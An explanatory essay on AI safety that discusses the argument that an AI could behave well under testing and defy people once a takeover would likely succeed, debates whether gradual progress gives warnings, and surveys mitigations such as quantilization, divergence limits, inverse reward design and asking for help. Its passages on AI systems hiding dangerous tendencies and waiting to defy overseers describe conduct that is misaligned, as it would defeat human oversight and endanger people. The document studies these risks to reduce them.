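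Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that gradual testing of AI systems eventually reaches a step that nobody can try out beforehand. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the time before AI systems could kill everyone or resist correction from the time after. Any test that people could recover from failing has to happen in the first period, but its results need to hold in the second.

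The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares such tests to choosing a dictator. Suppose we want to know whether our co-worker Bob would abuse power over the country, so we make him the mock dictator of a town. If he behaves well while the townspeople can remove him at any time, we learn very little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead try to make a weaker system believe that it has the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system fake options can fool is different from one that can see real options. Developers might also study a system's internal workings to predict what it would do, but the prediction would rely on a theory untested under the new conditions.

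The argument is about AI systems in general, but it also applies to a system that maximizes an inferred reward. The reward doesn't have to change for the system's behavior to change. Suppose cooperating scores 0 under the inferred reward, successfully defying people scores $G$, and failing scores $-L$. If the chance of success is $p$, defiance has the higher expected score when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

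If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, the system makes an attempt only when $p$ is above 90%. Below that level, it cooperates every time, and thousands of tests reveal nothing wrong. Even if its capabilities grow gradually, its behavior changes suddenly, and by then an attempt would probably succeed. If success is ten times as good as failure is bad, the system tries as soon as $p$ exceeds 9%, so its first attempt will probably fail and warn people. In either case, a system that expects its chances to improve may wait longer, unless it thinks people might replace it first.

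If the inferred reward is accurate, the system might have no reason to defy people, and $G$ would then be negative. But that system would pass the same tests as one that is waiting until defiance is more likely to succeed.

### Does gradual progress give people more chances?

Many of the book's critics think AI systems will improve gradually, and people will see plenty of failures before any could be fatal. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that no sharp line will separate before from after. Cybersecurity skills, long-term planning and other abilities will pass human levels at different times, and people will use AI systems to improve their own defenses. Bob would govern a real town, then a province, and only later a country, and there would be many versions of him. People would have no warning only if every version hid its intentions perfectly while still making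 mistakes at other tasks.

METR investigated an incident in 2026 in which AI agents acted on an outside company's systems. The incident fits the expectation that visible failures will come first, but it can't show that the last dangerous step will also come with a warning.

Collier (2025) makes a similar objection in *More Was Possible*. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get it right. She thinks the book's near-certainty about disaster depends on the assumption, which it hardly defends, that AI systems will jump rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She reports that Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on this.

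In the discussion of the non-review, one commenter replies that continuous progress doesn't remove the problem, because methods that worked when people could observe failures and learn from them must still work when a failure would kill the observers, however gradual the transition. *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly argues that although a weaker system's failed takeover attempt might provide useful information, it wouldn't be a second chance with a system strong enough to succeed.

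The non-review's side answers that developers never have to generalize directly from harmless failures to fatal ones. They go from the first $n$ problems to problem $n+1$, which is only slightly harder, then repeat the step. This is gradual extension, with the same strengths and weaknesses as before. It works well if dangerous tendencies grow smoothly and show up in behavior. It fails if a system learns to hide them before it could take over. In that case, as another commenter points out, developers can study only the systems that are bad at hiding, which may differ from the rest in important ways.

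Visible failures are also useful only if people respond to them properly. The non-review concedes that developers might explain them away, in which case people would have many chances and miss them all. Other participants worry that developers will make a failure less frequent without removing its cause. A falling failure rate would then look like progress even if the remaining failures were just harder to detect.

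Neither side can settle the matter by showing that the two situations differ. The differences matter only if they affect what people are relying on. As one critic in the discussion notes, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. With a takeover, there is at least a specific reason to expect that the differences might matter, because defiance that would have been pointless before could succeed afterward.

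Yudkowsky and Soares offer Newtonian mechanics as a warning, because it made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail badly for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light. At 90% of that speed, the craft's kinetic energy is about 3.2 times what Newton's formula gives. But the formula is already wrong by about 0.75% at 10% of the speed of light, so engineers who could launch a series of faster and faster probes would discover the problem well before it became serious. In the supplement's version, aliens will destroy the Earth if a single interstellar delivery fails, so nobody can launch the probes first. The example supports the critics if errors grow smoothly and people can learn from them, but it supports Yudkowsky and Soares if the only test that would reveal the problem would also be fatal.

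The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different objection in his response to *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He asks how, if present safety work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, anyone can be so confident that all of it will be insufficient, even with help from AI systems and some extra time. He gives 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient.

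MacAskill's question is a good reply to the claim that disaster is almost certain. But the commenter's question is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let a powerful system maximize an inferred reward. That person needs a positive reason to expect the test results to hold outside the tested conditions. Without one, even the low end of MacAskill's range would be a very large risk to accept.

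## What use of a locally tested reward is justified?

An analyst who can't justify maximizing an inferred reward can still use it. The easiest way is to suggest actions, as a navigation app recommends a route that the driver can ignore. But this is safe only if people can recognize bad suggestions, and it leaves much of a more capable system's ability unused. Researchers have therefore designed systems that optimize an uncertain reward cautiously or ask people for help.

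### Choosing at random from the best few percent

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization as an alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer needs a source of actions that people trust, such as the routes of careful drivers. It ranks these actions by inferred reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the source.

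A quantilizer therefore takes any given action at most $1/q$ times as often as the source does. Let $D(a)$ and $Q(a)$ be the probabilities that the source and the quantilizer take action $a$, and let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that the inferred reward leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose careful drivers cause an average of 1 cent of unrecorded harm per trip. If $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer causes at most $1 of this harm per trip on average, however wrong the inferred reward is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher inferred reward on average.

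In the earlier example of a rare error, one option in 1,000 was harmful. These harmful options had an average true value of −5 but scored far higher than any ordinary option. A maximizer that searched 10,000 options got an average true value of −3.5. A quantilizer that draws on the same options does better, unless $q$ is too small.

| $q$ | Chance of picking a harmful option | Average true value |
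|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | About 100% | −5 |

The best and worst results in the table are next to each other. An analyst who doesn't know how common the harmful options are can't use the inferred reward alone to tell which $q$ is safe. They also need to know how much harm the source causes on average and what multiple of that harm people could tolerate.

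The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. Suppose careful drivers take a certain turn 1% of the time at each of three junctions, independently, and only the three turns together lead onto a flooded road. They end up there on one trip in a million. If a car quantilizes each turn separately with $q = 0.01$, and the inferred reward favors these turns, it will take all three every time. The limit on harm grows from 100 times the source's to $100^3$, or a million, times. If each turn caused separate harm, the total would still be at most 100 times the source's.

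The car could avoid this by quantilizing whole trips, but it would then improve much less on the drivers. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions, each with normally distributed rewards. Choosing from the top 1% of whole plans would improve the inferred reward only a tenth as much as choosing from the top 1% at every decision.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where the trusted source would come from. Recorded trips may be good enough for a car, but there is no record of careful people redesigning a world economy. Even with a trusted source, a quantilizer can cause more harm than the source's average suggests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if the inferred reward can also leave out unlimited benefits. For example, half of the source's actions might have an unrecorded benefit of 100 and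 the other half an unrecorded harm of 100. These average to zero, but the quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. When the reward can leave out such benefits, only imitating the source has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing them. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. A system that fully optimized this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring recordings, and they beat full optimization in all three tasks. But they clearly beat ordinary imitation only in the hopping task with $q = 0.01$.

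### Softer selection in recent systems

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar form of mild selection on a simulated robot arm. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. The researchers then used a second simulation, to which they had added errors, to score each movement for progress and safety.

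Choosing the highest-scoring of 75 movements, instead of the model's first proposal, raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With accurate scores, the share reached 49.8%. More search helped on average, but it reduced safe completion in some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidate movements to 10% with 75.

The researchers then chose among the 75 movements at random, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability. At the best settings, this raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points for two of the three types of error, and by about one for the third. Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so the benefit is modest. The best setting also differed between types of error, and most of the gain disappeared when the selection only weakly favored higher-scoring movements.

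Rejecting every movement predicted to be unsafe didn't stop the system from choosing unsafe ones. When Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to one type of error, the number of unsafe movements chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Searching more candidates turned up more unsafe movements that were wrongly predicted to be safe, and a filter that relies on the same predictions can't remove them.

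*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to find the right amount of selection for language models. If the true reward has only one peak as selection gets stronger, a developer can search for that peak efficiently. But the developer needs some measurement of the true reward to know when they have passed the peak.

### Staying close to what people do

The KL penalty in RLHF discourages a system from changing how often it takes each action in a given situation, relative to a starting policy that is often an imitation of people. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for instead limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which tracks how often the system encounters each situation and takes each action there, because small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that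 usually gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy left patients with blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

Their guarantee depends on $r$, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards across the situations and actions of the starting policy. Let $G$ be the gain in inferred reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

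$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's actions in each situation, minus one. It penalizes rare, extreme departures much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, where a policy chose one-in-a-trillion plans one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

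To see how much this guarantees, suppose the inferred rewards of the starting policy's plans follow a normal distribution, and a system makes a single random choice from the plans with the highest inferred rewards.

| Plans the system chooses from | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain if $r = 0.9$ | Guaranteed true gain if $r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
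| Top 1% | 99 | −1.86 | 1.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | −11.6 | −1.10 |

A negative number means that the person could be worse off given that correlation, not that they will be. Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee any improvement from choosing among the top 0.1% of plans. The analyst also has to know $r$, but can't calculate it directly because they never observe the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these limits in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, among others. In the traffic simulation, the system's reward was the average speed of all cars. Without a limit, its self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. With a chi-squared limit on occupancy, the system achieved about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. The figure was about 86%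 for diabetes treatment but only about 21% for the pandemic, even under the best limit they tried. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the limit.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in general reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. The traffic and diabetes results suggest that the loss is sometimes small, but those simulations began with a usable policy and already contained the situations that a better policy needed. A limit based on the commuter's old routes would forbid both the new road and the quarry lane, because the commuter had never used either. A bad starting policy is also a problem, because the guarantee only compares the new policy with the starting one.

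*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses limiting how far ahead a system plans. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained language-model agents only on short-term results and people's approval of each step. This prevented the agents from exploiting their reward through multi-step plans, including in a software task. Such a system can still pursue long-term goals if the people approving its actions understand which steps lead to those goals. If they don't, they may approve harmful steps or reject useful ones.

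### Planning for the worst plausible reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how to infer what a designer probably meant by the reward she wrote. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and doesn't consider that it might encounter lava. If the robot optimizes her reward as written, it may drive through lava to save a few steps.

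Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants in the conditions where she tested it. It assumes that the probability of her writing $\tilde r$ when she really wants $r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\beta\,U(r,\,\tilde r)},$$

where $U(r, \tilde r)$ is the true reward that the robot would earn on the test maps by optimizing $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since those maps contain no lava, a reward that penalizes it fits the evidence just as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, even though Alice's reward gives a definite score for crossing it.

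The robot then scores each route under a sample of the rewards that Alice might have meant, and chooses the route whose worst score is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route takes 10 steps and crosses lava once, and the safe route takes 14 steps. Taken literally, Alice's reward favors the direct route by 4 points. But if one of the sampled rewards also subtracts 20 points for crossing lava, the direct route's worst score is −30, and the robot takes the safe route.

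In simulations with simple maps, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only sensor readings that differed from those for dirt and grass. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the terrains Alice knew about, because the method then had to infer both a reward that matched the behavior and how uncertain that reward was.

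The same approach could work for a reward inferred from behavior. If the commuter's weight on danger could be anywhere from 0 to 2, a car planning for the worst case would take the new road rather than the quarry lane. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. If it assumes the worst about everything new, it may miss most of the benefits people wanted from extrapolating.

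Worst-case planning also needs a sensible reference point. Adding 100 to every outcome's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which choice is best under that reward, but it can stop that candidate from ever being the worst case. The researchers got the best results by scoring routes relative to typical behavior on the test maps. They warn that the right reference point may differ for other problems, so even the cautious choice depends on the designer's judgment.

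### When the true reward isn't a candidate

Inverse reward design is one form of pessimistic optimization, which maximizes the lowest reward consistent with the data. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the idea to the correlation used by Laidlaw and colleagues. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the inferred one under the starting policy, and optimize for the worst of them. The true gain is then at least

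$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

This guarantee is slightly better. If $r$ is 0.9 and the system chooses from the top half of plans, the minimum gain rises from 0.40 to 0.46. In the experiments, the policies usually had better worst-case results than those from the earlier method, and their true rewards were similar.

Liu and colleagues had to choose a value for the correlation and say there is no principled way to find the best one. They also excluded from scoring any simulation runs that reached situations the starting policy had never encountered, and reported separately how often such situations occurred. This exclusion made the comparison possible, but it removed the cases where the reward is least reliable.

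Pessimism doesn't protect people if the true reward isn't among the candidates. Suppose a car considers many utilities for the commuter, but all of them depend only on minutes and dollars. The quarry lane takes less time than the new road and has no toll, so it scores higher under every candidate that penalizes delay and expense. The car will take the quarry lane even though it is planning for the worst case.

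Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. One of their methods assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its worst-case performance declined when they evaluated it with features missing during training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. Their more general method, which doesn't assume a list of features, held up better.

Developers have begun using pessimistic rewards for language models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Policies optimized against it did better without a penalty on KL divergence than with one, whereas policies optimized against the ordinary reward model needed the penalty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds a chi-squared limit into the selection of answers, so drawing more samples doesn't have to mean optimizing the reward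 more strongly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes any answer whose quality is uncertain. Each method needs a way to identify where the reward is unreliable. A penalty for uncertainty won't help if the reward model scores an answer wrongly but the estimated uncertainty is low.

### Asking and deferring

A system that doesn't know what someone wants can often ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be important for inverse reward design, since the robot could ask Alice about the pot of gold instead of avoiding it. An uncertain system also has a reason to let people stop it, because their objection is evidence about the reward.

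The value of asking depends on how uncertain the system is. Suppose a car has narrowed the weight a commuter gives danger to either 0 or 2, and being asked is as bad for the commuter as one extra minute of driving. If the weight is 2, the quarry lane is far worse than a safe road, so the car should ask unless the weight is almost certainly 0.

The main objection is that a wrong model can make the system confident too early. Suppose the car starts with even odds that the commuter minds danger, but its map lists the new road's danger as 2 when it is really 1. Every time the commuter takes the new road, the car counts it as evidence that they don't mind danger. After ten typical mornings, the odds are about 63 to 1 that they don't, which leaves a 1.6% chance that they do. By the car's figures, the lane loses 4 if the commuter minds danger and asking loses 0.1, so the car should ask only while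 that chance is above 2.5%. It has therefore stopped asking, and more observations of the same roads will only make it more confident.

A system could be more cautious about which models it trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends a method by Cohen and colleagues for imitating a person and asking for help. The system keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It uses the remaining probability to ask. Suppose three models of the commuter make these predictions:

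| Model | New road | Motorway | Town road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Third | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Lowest probability | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 85%, so the car asks the commuter what to do on the other 15% of mornings. If one of the models is right, the car never takes any action more often than the commuter would, unless the commuter tells it to. It won't take the quarry lane on its own if any model gives that route zero probability.

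The cautious imitator can also serve as the starting policy for a system that optimizes a reward. With high probability, a limit on KL divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. An ordinary learned imitator doesn't have this guarantee, because it may give some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimizer can make those actions much more likely.

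This approach still depends on a good enough model among the candidates and on useful answers from people, which are much easier to get for a trip down a quarry lane than for a thirty-year plan for a city.

### Matching the use to the evidence

A reward that fits one environment may fail as soon as the transition law changes, so it supports little beyond forecasts in similar conditions. If the reward also predicts behavior after a modest change, it can support forecasts for other changes of the same kind. It can also support mild selection among actions that people already take, if those actions do little harm and people can correct mistakes.

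Several dissimilar tests can reveal more of the reward, so they support cautious planning in new arrangements of familiar situations. Tests that separate means from ends can justify finding new ways to achieve a goal, such as looking for healthier ice cream for Alice. If a plan depends on something the tests didn't vary, the system should still ask.

| Evidence for the reward | Use it supports |
|---|---|
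| Fit in one environment | Forecasts in similar conditions, and suggestions that people can check |
| One nearby test | Forecasts of similar changes, and mild selection among people's usual actions |
| Several dissimilar tests | Pessimistic planning across the tested range, with limits on departure and a way to undo mistakes |
| Tests that separate means from ends | New ways of reaching the tested ends, with questions about anything the tests left out |
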